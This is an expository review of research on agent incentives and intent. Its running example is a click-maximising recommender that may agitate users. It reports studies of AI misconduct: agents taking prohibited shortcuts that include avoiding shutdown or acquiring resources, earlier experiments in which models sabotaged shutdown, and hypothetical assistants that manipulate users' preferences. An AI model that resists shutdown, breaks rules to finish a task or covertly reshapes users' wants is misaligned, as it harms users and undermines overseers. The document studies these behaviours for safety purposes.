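Each kind implies the ones below it. For example, an incentive that is present under every policy is present under every optimal policy. Since some policy is always optimal, the incentive is also present under at least one optimal policy.

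The two "optimal" kinds suit a fully trained system. The other two also cover systems whose other decisions are still poor, as they might be halfway through training. An agent that sets the first digit at random still has a weak incentive on the second digit, because choosing 9 opens the lock one time in ten and any other digit never opens it. An incentive can therefore grow as an agent gets better at its other decisions. A feed, for example, might gain little from arousing curiosity on Monday until it has learned what to show curious users on Tuesday.

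The path test can still rule incentives out. We pick one decision, redraw all the others as chance nodes, and look for a path from the chosen decision through *X* to a utility node. Carey proves that if there is no such path, none of the four kinds of incentive on *X* is present at that decision. This holds because a model can give a chance node any function, just as an agent can give a decision any rule, so the redrawn diagram covers every way the agent might make its other decisions. If there is a path, we learn only that the weakest kind, the E-pre-optimal incentive, is possible.

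In the two-day feed, a path runs to Monday night's opinion from Monday's choice but not from Tuesday's, so the test rules out a control incentive on that opinion at Tuesday's choice. Testing each choice separately recovers the detail we lost by treating the whole policy as one decision.

### More than one agent

Holding other decisions fixed is riskier when they belong to other agents, who may adapt. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an adversary who behaves more cautiously after learning that an agent has extra information. The agent can end up worse off for having the information, which can't happen to an agent acting alone, because it could ignore what it learned.

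A social media platform shares its environment with the people who write the posts, and they may write angrier posts if they learn that the platform promotes them. Carey expects that a single-agent analysis of such cases could be wrong in both directions. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to the others', which limits what the agents will do. A test that took this limit into account might rule out incentives that the path test can't. But agents who observe and respond to one another's policies can create routes of influence that the original arrows don't show, so the path test might also wrongly rule out an incentive.

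Everitt and colleagues describe an actor-critic system where the test misses the behaviour. One component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) scores them. The actor maximises the critic's score, while the critic maximises the accuracy of its reward predictions. Once the critic predicts well, the actor changes the state of the world in whatever way brings more reward. The actor behaves as though it had an instrumental control incentive on the state, but no path runs from its action through the state to its own utility, which is the critic's score.

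This is the Q-learner's problem in another form. Carey notes that, for the Q-learner, drawing the component that makes the estimates as a second agent wouldn't change which variables pass the test. Hammond and colleagues formalised diagrams with several agents in 2023, and Carey left a full analysis of incentives in them to future work. Until there is one, Everitt and colleagues suggest using the single-decision test only where no other part of the system would adapt to the hypothetical change in the incentive's definition.

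### Running the test in software

*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) presents a Python library that runs the path test. The user lists the diagram's arrows and says which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. Describing the recommender takes six arrows and no probabilities. Because the library applies the theorem literally, it reports that the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions, clicks and the posts. It also reports value of control for original opinions, the model of those opinions, influenced opinions and clicks.

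Removing an arrow takes one line of code, so it is easy to check how much a conclusion depends on a disputed arrow. For example, without the arrow from influenced opinions to clicks, influenced opinions would no longer pass the test.

The user can also add probabilities and have the library find an optimal policy or calculate expected utility after an intervention. In simple cases, this is enough to check the definition. In the two-post example, apolitical posts always leave users calm, so the nested counterfactual amounts to showing political posts while setting every user's opinion to calm. The library would calculate 0.40 expected clicks with this intervention and 0.80 without it, which confirms the incentive.

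This shortcut fails if users react differently to the same post. We would then have to set each user's opinion to the value that user would have had, which requires the hidden variables of a structural causal influence model. In 2021 Fox and colleagues listed support for structural causal models as a likely extension of the Causal Incentives project's library, *PyCID*. This would allow it to calculate instrumental control incentives numerically. They also planned to cover incentives in diagrams with several decisions or several agents. Version 0.8 can calculate optimal policies, the effects of interventions and Nash equilibria, but it checks for incentives using graphical criteria.

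## Control as a means, as a side effect and as an intention

A feed might agitate its users because agitated users click more, or because its most clickable posts happen to agitate people. If the operator stopped counting the clicks that come from agitation, the first feed would benefit from changing its posts, but the second would not. An instrumental control incentive covers only influence that affects the agent's utility. Researchers have separate concepts for what an agent has an incentive to control, what it changes as a side effect and what it intends.

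### What an agent would gain from control

Value of control compares the best an agent can do through its own decision with the best it could do if it could also set a variable directly. In *Agent Incentives*, a variable *X* has positive value of control if

$$\max_{\pi} E_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi,\,g} E_{\pi}[U_{g}].$$

The left side is the expected utility of an optimal policy. On the right, the agent chooses both a policy and a new function *g* for *X*, and *g* can use only the inputs that *X* already had.

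Carey gives the example of a player who earns 1 point for guessing how a hidden coin has landed. The player is right half the time, for an expected 0.5 points. With control of the coin, the player could place it heads up, guess heads and earn 1 point. The value of control is the difference, 0.5 points, even though the player can't touch the coin, so it doesn't help us predict the player's guess. The same goes for the chess program that would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation but can't cause it.

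To test a diagram for value of control, we look for a chain of arrows from *X* to a utility node, whether or not the decision leads to *X*. Ross Shachter gave this condition in 1986, and *Agent Incentives* tightened it by first deleting the arrows from observations that the agent can ignore. Suppose a platform can see the colour of each user's phone, which has nothing to do with the user's opinions or clicks. A chain runs from colour to posts to clicks, because a policy could choose posts by colour. But doing so can't increase clicks, so we delete the arrow from colour to posts, and there is no longer a chain from colour to clicks.

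More exactly, we delete the arrow from an observation to a decision if the observation adds no information about the utility that the decision affects, once we know the decision and everything else the agent observes. A standard graphical test called d-separation shows when the arrows guarantee this. *Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram admits positive value of control on *X* if and only if a directed path from *X* to a utility node remains after the pruning.

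The recommender's diagram has nothing to prune, so *PyCID* reported value of control for every variable except the posts. The platform's model of the user's opinions has value of control because a more accurate model could help the platform choose posts. An agent can therefore value control of a variable just for the information it would provide.

If a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable other than the decision, it also admits value of control, because the path from the decision through the variable to utility includes a path from the variable to utility. But in a particular model, an agent can have the incentive without the value of control. In the original click example, the platform already gets 0.80 clicks by agitating everyone with political posts, and no other combination of post and opinion gets more. Setting opinions directly would add nothing, so their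 value of control is zero, even though the platform depends on agitation for half its clicks. Value of control measures what an agent could still gain, so it may not reflect influence the agent already has.

A response incentive runs in the opposite direction, from a variable to the agent's decision. An agent has one on *X* if, under every optimal policy, some change to *X* would change the decision in some circumstances. The diagram must have a path from *X* to the decision after the same pruning. Whether a response incentive is desirable depends on the variable. *Agent Incentives* describes a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school. Race affects which school people attend, and the school affects their grades, so an accurate predictor has a response incentive on race, which is unfair. But we would want an AI system to have a response incentive on its shutdown button.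 A recommender that matches posts to the opinions users arrive with responds to those opinions, but it need not have an incentive to change them.

### Influence as a side effect

Suppose political posts got 0.80 clicks from calm and agitated users alike, and apolitical posts got 0.50 from both. The platform would still show everyone political posts, and everyone would still end up agitated. But agitation would make no difference to clicks, so the platform would have no instrumental control incentive on opinion. Carey similarly mentions that users may prefer to click on persuasive videos even before the videos have changed their preferences.

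Carey defines impact incentives to cover such cases. We choose a baseline policy, such as showing everyone apolitical posts, a way to measure the distance between two values of *X*, and a threshold above zero. There is an impact incentive on *X* if every optimal policy moves *X* further than the threshold from its baseline value, for at least one setting of the hidden variables. If we score a calm user as 0 and an agitated user as 1, political posts move opinion by 1 from the apolitical baseline, so any threshold below 1 gives an impact incentive. As printed, Carey's definition applies only to variables that the decision doesn't affect. This is presumably a slip, since no policy could have an impact on those variables and his criterion requires the decision to affect *X*.

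Under that criterion, a diagram admits an impact incentive on *X* if and only if arrows lead from the decision to *X* and from the decision to a utility node. The two routes can be separate. If the decision doesn't lead to *X*, *X* is the same under every policy. If the decision doesn't lead to utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which has no impact relative to itself. If both routes exist, we can build a model in which *X* and utility both copy the decision. The optimal decision is then 1, and a baseline of always choosing 0 gives a different *X*.

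The impact criterion flags two influences that the path test in the previous section did not: the influence on how users describe the platform to their friends, and the influence on opinions through the choice of news channels.

The criterion also covers nearly everything else, because any useful agent makes decisions that affect its utility, and every variable downstream of such a decision then meets it. The criterion is useful for listing what an optimal agent might change, but it can't identify which of those changes benefit the agent.

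This distinction explains the word "instrumental". Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman criticised the original concept, then called a "control incentive", because an agent without one could still influence the variable. The researchers who proposed the concept agreed that an agent may influence a variable as a side effect of pursuing its real objective, especially if the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. They said the concept does capture the agent's instrumental goals, and they renamed it to reflect this. Armstrong thought the danger was greater than a side effect, since an agent could learn to act just as if it were manipulating the variable.

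A single influence can be partly useful and partly unnecessary. Take the original click example again, but suppose a political post earns 0.55 clicks from a calm user instead of 0.40:

| | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical post | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Political post | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The political post is still optimal, with 0.80 clicks against 0.50 for an apolitical post. The platform still has an instrumental control incentive on opinion, because the political post would get only 0.55 clicks if the user had stayed calm. But 0.55 is still more than 0.50. If the platform got no credit for the effect of its posts on opinion, it would still show everyone political posts, and everyone would still be agitated.

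In the original example, removing that credit would have changed the platform's choice, since a political post would then have earned 0.40. The formal incentive is present in both cases, so a designer who finds it can't tell from that alone whether removing it will protect users. The designer also needs to know how much the post would earn without its effect on opinion.

### Defining intention

We often judge people by what they intended, and some definitions of manipulation require intent. In 2015, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed a definition of intent based on influence diagrams. They hypothetically deleted nodes to find which ones an optimal policy was trying to influence. *Agent Incentives* describes their concept as more refined than an instrumental control incentive, because it includes only the variables that determine what the optimal policy does. The paper adds that the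 concept was not properly formalised. Joseph Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner published a version for structural causal models in 2018.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* builds on the 2018 version. Its basic idea is that an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good had it also been certain to bring about that outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to burn the garage, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

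This matches what lawyers call direct intent, which requires that the person wanted the outcome. Indirect intent covers the almost certain side effects of what the person wanted. Someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends to kill the passengers. A platform that knew its popular posts would agitate people could indirectly intend to agitate them, even if it gained nothing from doing so.

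Often no single outcome is a sufficient reason for an action. Alice might give to charity because she wants to help people, look generous and get a tax deduction, but prefer to keep her money if she could have only one of these. The definition therefore allows a set of outcomes to be jointly sufficient. The set can't include unnecessary outcomes, so the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives, doesn't count as intended.

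In symbols, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\hat{\pi}$ an alternative it could have followed, and *Y* a set of variables. The main condition is

$$E_{\pi}[U] \leq E_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_{\pi}}].$$

On the right, the agent follows the alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$, but the variables in *Y* take the values they would have had under the original policy $\pi$. If the alternative then does at least as well as the original, those values are a sufficient reason for choosing $\pi$ over $\hat{\pi}$. The full definition can fix the variables at these values in only some settings of the hidden variables, and it requires that no smaller set of variables or settings would be enough.

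The restriction to particular settings excludes outcomes that an agent gets by luck. Suppose a video recommender earns utility whenever a video is playing, and users sometimes fall asleep with the app open. *The Reasons that Agents Act* argues that the recommender intends users to watch only in settings where its choice of video determines whether they do. The 2018 definition of intending to "bring about" an outcome requires that outcome to be the best one possible, so it gives the opposite result if a sleeping user is best for the recommender. Under that definition, the recommender intends the watching that happens during sleep, which it can't cause, but not the watching that its videos cause.

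Intention also depends on the agent's beliefs. In a well-known philosophical example, a man on his way to kill his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. The definition of intention therefore uses a model of the world as the agent understands it, while the definition of an instrumental control incentive uses a model of the world as it is. A recommender with no representation of users' opinions could have an incentive to change them without being able to intend it.

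### Two tests of intent

Intention and the incentive share a path test, but their results can differ in particular models. In the original click example, we can assume for simplicity that every user behaves identically and that the platform understands them correctly.

If apolitical posts were also certain to agitate users, they would get 0.60 clicks. This is still less than 0.80, so agitation isn't enough to make the alternative as good, and the platform doesn't intend to agitate users under the definition above. That seems odd, because political posts get more clicks only by agitating people.

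Carey calls this kind of intent "additive", because it gives the alternative policy the influence that the chosen one had. He adds a second kind, "subtractive" intent, which takes the influence away from the chosen policy:

$$E_{\pi}[U_{Y_{\hat{\pi}}}] \leq E_{\hat{\pi}}[U].$$

The chosen policy must do better than the alternative to begin with, and *Y* must again contain nothing unnecessary. If political posts left users as calm as apolitical posts do, they would earn 0.40 clicks, less than 0.50. The platform therefore has subtractive intent to influence opinion. Carey notes that this kind of intent is closer to an instrumental control incentive, since both start from the optimal policy and replace its influence on the variable. The incentive requires only that the replacement changes utility, whereas subtractive intent requires it to remove the policy's whole advantage over the alternative.

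When a political post earns 0.55 clicks from a calm user, it keeps its advantage even if it can no longer influence the user's opinion. The instrumental control incentive remains but the subtractive intent disappears, which is consistent with the earlier observation that the platform would show political posts anyway.

These results depend on how we draw the diagram. So far it has had nodes only for posts, opinion and clicks, but we could add one for a post's immediate appeal, which would carry the post's direct effect on clicks. In the original example, giving apolitical posts both the appeal of political posts and their agitating effect on opinion would raise their clicks to 0.80. The appeal alone would give 0.40 and the agitation alone 0.60. Agitation would then be one of two joint reasons, like Alice's reasons for giving to charity, so the platform would have additive intent to agitate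 users.

The extra node also restores subtractive intent in the 0.55 case, because the political post loses its advantage only if it loses both its appeal and its effect on opinion. So an analyst can change whether the platform counts as having an intention by adding a node, even though the platform, its users and their clicks stay the same. To decide whether a change to the objective will help, it seems better to ask directly what the platform would do if its influence on opinion earned it nothing.

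### When the influence costs clicks

An agent can also have an instrumental control incentive on a variable when its influence there lowers its utility. Suppose the figures are:

| | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical post | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Political post | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Political posts still agitate everyone, and they are still optimal, with 0.70 clicks against 0.50. If users had stayed calm, political posts would have received 0.90 clicks. Since 0.90 differs from 0.70, there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion. But agitation reduces clicks by 0.20, so it can't be why the platform chose political posts.

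As expected, neither test shows intent here. Political posts would still beat apolitical ones if they left users calm, so there is no subtractive intent. There is no additive intent either, because an apolitical post that agitated users would earn only 0.40. Adding a node for appeal wouldn't change this, since the appeal of political posts is a sufficient reason to choose them.

The last figure matters because an apolitical post that earned 0.75 clicks from agitated users would do better than the political post once agitation was guaranteed. The platform would then have additive intent to agitate users in the three-node diagram, even though agitation reduces clicks on the platform's chosen posts.

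The formal incentive does not imply that the platform wants agitated users. If someone wrote a political post that kept people calm and earned 0.90 clicks, the platform would switch to it. In this example, the incentive is to calm people down. An analyst can tell an incentive to agitate users from an incentive to calm them by checking whether the substitution in the definition raises or lowers utility.

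The table compares the four versions of the click example, using a diagram with nodes only for posts, opinion and clicks. In all four, political posts are optimal and agitate everyone, so there is an impact incentive relative to apolitical posts. None of the four has additive intent on opinion.

| Version | Positive value of control on opinion? | Instrumental control incentive on opinion? | Subtractive intent to influence opinion? |
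|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | No | Yes | Yes |
| Opinion makes no difference to clicks | No | No | No |
| Political post earns 0.55 from a calm user | No | Yes | No |
| Agitation costs clicks | Yes | Yes | No |

### Looking for reasons in behaviour

We cannot read these figures off a trained system, and we often do not know what it believes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* therefore offers a behavioural version of its definition of intention. Roughly, if guaranteeing an outcome makes the agent change its policy, that outcome was among its reasons for the original policy. The paper proves that this version matches the original definition if the agent adapts optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

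One example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. Earlier researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour, even though training had rewarded it for getting the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course when the coin moved, so under the behavioural definition it intended to get the coin.

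The paper also tests GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. In one test, the instructions were to make the user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana, but kept trying if the user mentioned an apple instead. In another version, the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey", then towards "banana" once the user had said "monkey". Getting the user to say "monkey" is a small example of influencing a user as a means to something else, although the instructions supplied both the goal and the means.

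Another test shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. The paper suggests that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the extra sentence named the explosive. Alternatively, the sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than establish that the user already knew how to make the explosive. With language models, it is hard to change one fact in a prompt without changing how the model interprets the rest.

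Guaranteeing an outcome can also fail to reveal additive intent. If we guaranteed agitation in the original click example, the platform would keep showing political posts, and we might conclude that agitation wasn't a reason for its choice. If we instead prevented posts from agitating anyone, the platform would switch to apolitical posts. A tester should ideally try both interventions.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, use the second approach, removing the benefit of an action to see whether agents still take it. They gave AI agents seven routine computer tasks, such as managing a budget or finishing a job before a deadline. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. Some shortcuts involved acquiring resources or avoiding a shutdown, which are standard examples of instrumental goals. The prompts didn't point out the shortcut, and a program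 checked the state of the computer afterwards to see whether the agent had used it.

Every task came in eight variants. The rules prohibited the shortcut in most, but allowed it in two. In one of these two the shortcut helped with the task, and in the other it didn't. Comparing them shows whether the shortcut's usefulness affects behaviour when permission stays the same. Ten models attempted each task three times in each variant, which gives 210 runs per variant and 1,680 in all.

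Agents took the permitted shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it was useless. Based on the reported differences, they took it in about 17 runs out of 210 when it was useful and 1 when it wasn't. If agents had taken shortcuts only because they misread the rules or liked trying out tools, we would expect usefulness to matter less. The result therefore supports an instrumental explanation. But even when the shortcut was useful and permitted, agents didn't take it in over 90% of runs, probably in part because the official procedure also worked.

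The other variants help to interpret this result:

| Comparison | Change in how often agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Official procedure blocked, shortcut still prohibited | +15.7 points |
| Shortcut permitted instead of prohibited | +6.2 points |
| Rules vague instead of clear | +4.8 points |
| Success described as critical | No change |

Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the number of runs with a shortcut from 4 to 37 out of 210. An agent could then finish the task only by breaking the rules. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference, which suggests that what a shortcut could achieve mattered more than how urgent the prompt sounded.

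Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also examined the records of the 86 runs in which agents took a shortcut, and judged that in 83 of them the agent did so to complete the task. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened a document setting out the relevant rules. The shortcuts look more like a last resort than a plan to gain power, and the researchers found no evidence of coherent strategic planning against users' intentions.

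The vague-rules result shows why tests like this need controls. Earlier experiments found that models often sabotaged attempts to shut them down, but a follow-up analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions. A model that disables a shutdown mechanism may be following its instructions to finish the task as the higher priority, without pursuing its own survival even as a means. The benchmark reduces this ambiguity by stating the official procedure clearly.

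The evidence is limited. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the runs with shortcuts, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 85%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. Making a shortcut useless might also make agents less likely to notice or investigate it, and the researchers acknowledge that their variants don't rule out every other cause. None of the tasks involved a live user, so the results don't show whether a model would influence someone's preferences for instrumental reasons. The same design could test this by comparing otherwise similar cases in which changing a user's mind would or wouldn't help the model succeed.

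The table gives the conditions for each concept. "After pruning" means after deleting the arrows from observations that the agent can ignore.

| Concept | What must be true of variable *X* | Arrows the diagram needs |
|---|---|---|
| Value of control | Setting *X* directly would raise the highest utility the agent can get | From *X* to utility, after pruning |
| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, some change to *X* would change the decision | From *X* to the decision, after pruning |
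| Instrumental control incentive | Under every optimal policy, utility would differ if *X* alone responded to another decision | From the decision through *X* to utility |
| Impact incentive | Every optimal policy moves *X* further than a set distance from its baseline value | From the decision to *X*, and from the decision to utility |
| Additive intent | Another policy would do at least as well if *X*, perhaps with other variables, took the values it has under the chosen policy | From the decision through *X* to utility |
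| Subtractive intent | The chosen policy would lose its advantage if *X*, perhaps with other variables, took the values it has under another policy | From the decision through *X* to utility |

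## When influence on a user's preferences is manipulation

Suppose a language-tutoring program chooses what its pupils read and is scored on how much they learn. Like the earlier program that gained from making students curious, it has an incentive to change its pupils' interests, because a pupil who comes to enjoy Spanish football reports will read them in the evenings too. Few pupils would mind this. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the similar example of a system that decides the order of maths exercises. The system's designers want it to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't. An incentive to influence a user is therefore not sufficient for manipulation.

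An instrumental control incentive isn't necessary for manipulation either. Carroll and colleagues point out that even an untrained program with random settings could, with a tiny probability, do something extremely manipulative. A more realistic case is a language model that learns by predicting text that people wrote, including novels full of flattery and guilt-tripping. Training compares each predicted word with a text that already exists. A reader's state of mind doesn't affect that comparison, so the path test rules out an instrumental control incentive on readers. The model may still guilt-trip a user for ending a conversation, because people in its training text did the same.

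Carroll and colleagues also use "incentive" in a looser sense, for any behaviour that training rewards. In that sense the model does have an incentive to guilt-trip, because doing so matches the training text. They conclude that an analyst has to look at the whole training setup, including the data, not just the objective.

### Four conditions and some hard cases

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition of manipulation. They find that existing definitions draw on four conditions:

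- **Incentive:** influencing the person increases the reward the system gets in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as though it is reasoning or planning about how the influence will serve its objective.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves the person worse off.

The case for requiring intent is that the other three conditions can hold by accident. A recommender that tries out posts at random while it learns might show a gambling story to someone who then loses a month's wages. The story would have gotten clicks, the user wouldn't have known why it appeared, and the story would have harmed them. But if the recommender never does anything like it again, "manipulation" seems the wrong word.

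The case against defining manipulation by intent is that there is no agreed way to measure intent in a machine. The formal definitions in the previous section require the agent's own model of the world, which is hard to extract from a language model. Philosophers also disagree about how much intent a human manipulator needs. Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, argues that people can manipulate others without realising it, as long as they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how they do so.

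One version of the imitating model might repeat a guilt-trip whatever the user replies. Another might drop it as soon as the user agrees to stay, which is some evidence that it was trying to keep the user there. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. By that definition, only the second version looks like a manipulator, although a user who gives in to the first message has had the same experience with both.

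Carroll and colleagues use covertness to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Influence that people know about is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't. Neither category suits someone who knows exactly why an app counts their "streak" of daily visits, dislikes it, and opens the app at midnight anyway. The person doesn't assent, but "coercion" doesn't fit well because the app hasn't taken away their other options. Ashton and Franklin (2022) take the opposite view in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, holding that people can be manipulated even if they are aware of the influence and understand how it works.

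It is also unclear what a person has to be unaware of for influence to be covert. Users might not know that a system is choosing their posts, how it chooses them, or how its operator trained it. If not knowing about the training were enough, nearly every feed would be covert, and so would the language tutor. Asking users doesn't settle this, because they may be wrong about how the system works, and the question may prompt them to say it influenced them.

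It is also unclear whether manipulation has to be harmful. Changing the default on an organ donor form greatly increases the number of donors, partly because people don't bother to change it. Many would call this beneficial, so either manipulation can be harmless or bypassing someone's deliberation is itself a harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many ethicists regard manipulation as intrinsically harmful because manipulated people are not in control of their own behaviour.

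*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which classifies emotional manipulation in conversations with AI systems, identifies manipulation by features such as how hidden the influence is and whether it exploits vulnerabilities. It treats whether the manipulation is wrong as a separate question, which depends partly on whether the user benefits. This seems better than including harm in the definition, because people can then agree that the donor form manipulates even if they disagree about whether it should.

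### Whose interests the influence serves

Some recent definitions of manipulation depend mostly on who benefits. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, describe an agent that nudges someone to stand up. The nudge supports the person's interests if the agent gives it because their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may exploit them if the agent gives it mainly to meet an insurer's compliance requirement. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that current frameworks can't yet reliably distinguish beneficial support and legitimate persuasion from manipulation.

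*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots that adapt to their users, defines manipulation partly by who benefits. A robot manipulates people if it exploits their thoughts or feelings to steer them in ways that mainly serve the system's or designer's objectives instead of the user's "reflective interests". Under this definition, evaluators cannot identify manipulation just by detecting influence.

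The path test can't detect it either, because the diagram has the same arrows whether the agent is scored on the user's health or on the insurer's compliance figures.

Judging influence by the user's interests works for the insurer because the nudge doesn't change what the user wants. It works less well when a system changes the wants we would use to judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables, so it does that instead. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though she would have been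 horrified by this outcome when she gave the instruction.

### Judging by changing wants

To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, which normally has a single fixed reward function. Their version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has

1. a set of states of the world, *s*,
2. a set of cognitive states, $\theta$, which cover whatever affects the person's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and moods,
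3. a set of actions, *a*,
4. a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each new state of the world and each new cognitive state, and
5. a separate reward function $R_\theta$ for each cognitive state.

The same event can therefore get different scores depending on which version of the person judges it. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

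Their main example concerns Bob, who doesn't believe in conspiracy theories. In each round the system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob in his natural state gives the content −100. Bob the conspiracy theorist gives it +100. Suppose for simplicity that doing nothing always scores 0, and that there are three rounds:

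| Whose wants judge all three rounds? | Never show the content | Always show it |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's wants at the start | 0 | −300 |
| Bob's wants at the time of each round | 0 | +100 |
| Bob's wants at the end | 0 | +300 |

The middle row is the "real-time" objective, $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. The first showing lowers the total by 100 because Bob still dislikes the content, but he likes the next two. With two rounds the total would be zero, and with more than three it would be higher still. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement implicitly have this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They compare the last row to the usual way of training language models on human ratings, in which people judge a response after reading it.

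Carroll and colleagues argue that even if we made the cognitive state part of the state of the world, so that one reward function could cover everything, we would still have to decide how to count a change from one cognitive state to another. The most obvious way to do that is again the real-time objective.

Bob's original wants are not always the right standard. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants. Judging by those initial wants, the best policy is to keep showing him the content. If he drifts back to his natural state by chance, the system will turn him into a conspiracy theorist again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Their more everyday example is a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns.

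Judging outcomes by a user's initial preferences can even give a system a reason to change the user. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but hasn't pursued it. If his assistant persuades him to become one, he will come to hate it. An assistant that judges every outcome by his original ambition will still push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he is unhappy from then on.

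Another idea is to stop the system from planning far ahead. If it considers only one round, it has no reason to show Bob the content under the real-time objective. But a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets more engagement now but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A system that looks further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues prove roughly that, under the real-time objective, making an irreversible change to a person becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead, provided it can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it.

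### Eight objectives and a trade-off

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each one fails in at least one of their examples:

| Objective | Whose wants count | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Makes Bob a conspiracy theorist if there are at least three rounds |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Makes Bob a conspiracy theorist even in one round |
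| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in bad starting points, and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | Can't help people improve on that development, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must leave that development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
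| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Chooses clickbait |
| Privileged reward | A version of the person that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD is their own proposal, and it tries to allow good influence without deciding in general which influence is good. "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy $\pi$ has this property if every reachable version of the person expects to do at least as well under it as under doing nothing:

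$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta.$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward according to version $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that can't be made better for any version without making it worse for another. The language tutor would pass if the pupil, who doesn't yet care about Spanish football, and the fan they could become would both prefer these lessons to no tutor.

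The test's weakness is that any version of the person can veto a policy. The tutor fails the test if the pupil could also become someone who resents having spent years on Spanish and rates the lessons as worse than no lessons. In Bob's case, any conspiracy content makes things worse by the standard of his natural self, so the system can only do nothing. The test also seems to get harder to pass as systems become more powerful, because "reachable" covers every version of the person that some policy could produce, including policies nobody would want to use.

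Carroll and colleagues therefore find that designers face a trade-off. A designer can insist that nobody, at any stage, should be worse off by their own standards, but may end up with a system that does nothing. The designer can instead decide which influences are acceptable, but risks getting it wrong.

The examples are tiny and use invented numbers. They prove that each of the eight objectives can fail, but they don't show how often that would happen with real people or rule out a better one. Carroll and colleagues suggest only that a straightforward solution "may not exist". They are cautiously optimistic that systems could still behave acceptably, since people often manage to help one another without a theory of which version of a friend has authority.

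A better objection is that we could ignore what Bob wants as a conspiracy theorist because he wants it only because of false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues agree that separating beliefs from preferences is important, and that a designer could judge events by what the person would want with correct beliefs. But current methods for learning what people want don't separate the two, and somebody would have to decide which beliefs are correct. That is easy for some conspiracy theories but much harder for most political or religious opinions.

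They also observe that changing the story may change our verdict even if the mathematics stays the same. Suppose the system gets Bob to go running. He hates running when he is unfit, loves it when he is fit, and loses his fitness as soon as he stops. The numbers could be the same as before, but many people would now side with the Bob who runs. If so, no formula that uses only the rewards and transitions can give the right answer in both stories.

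### Wants about one's own wants

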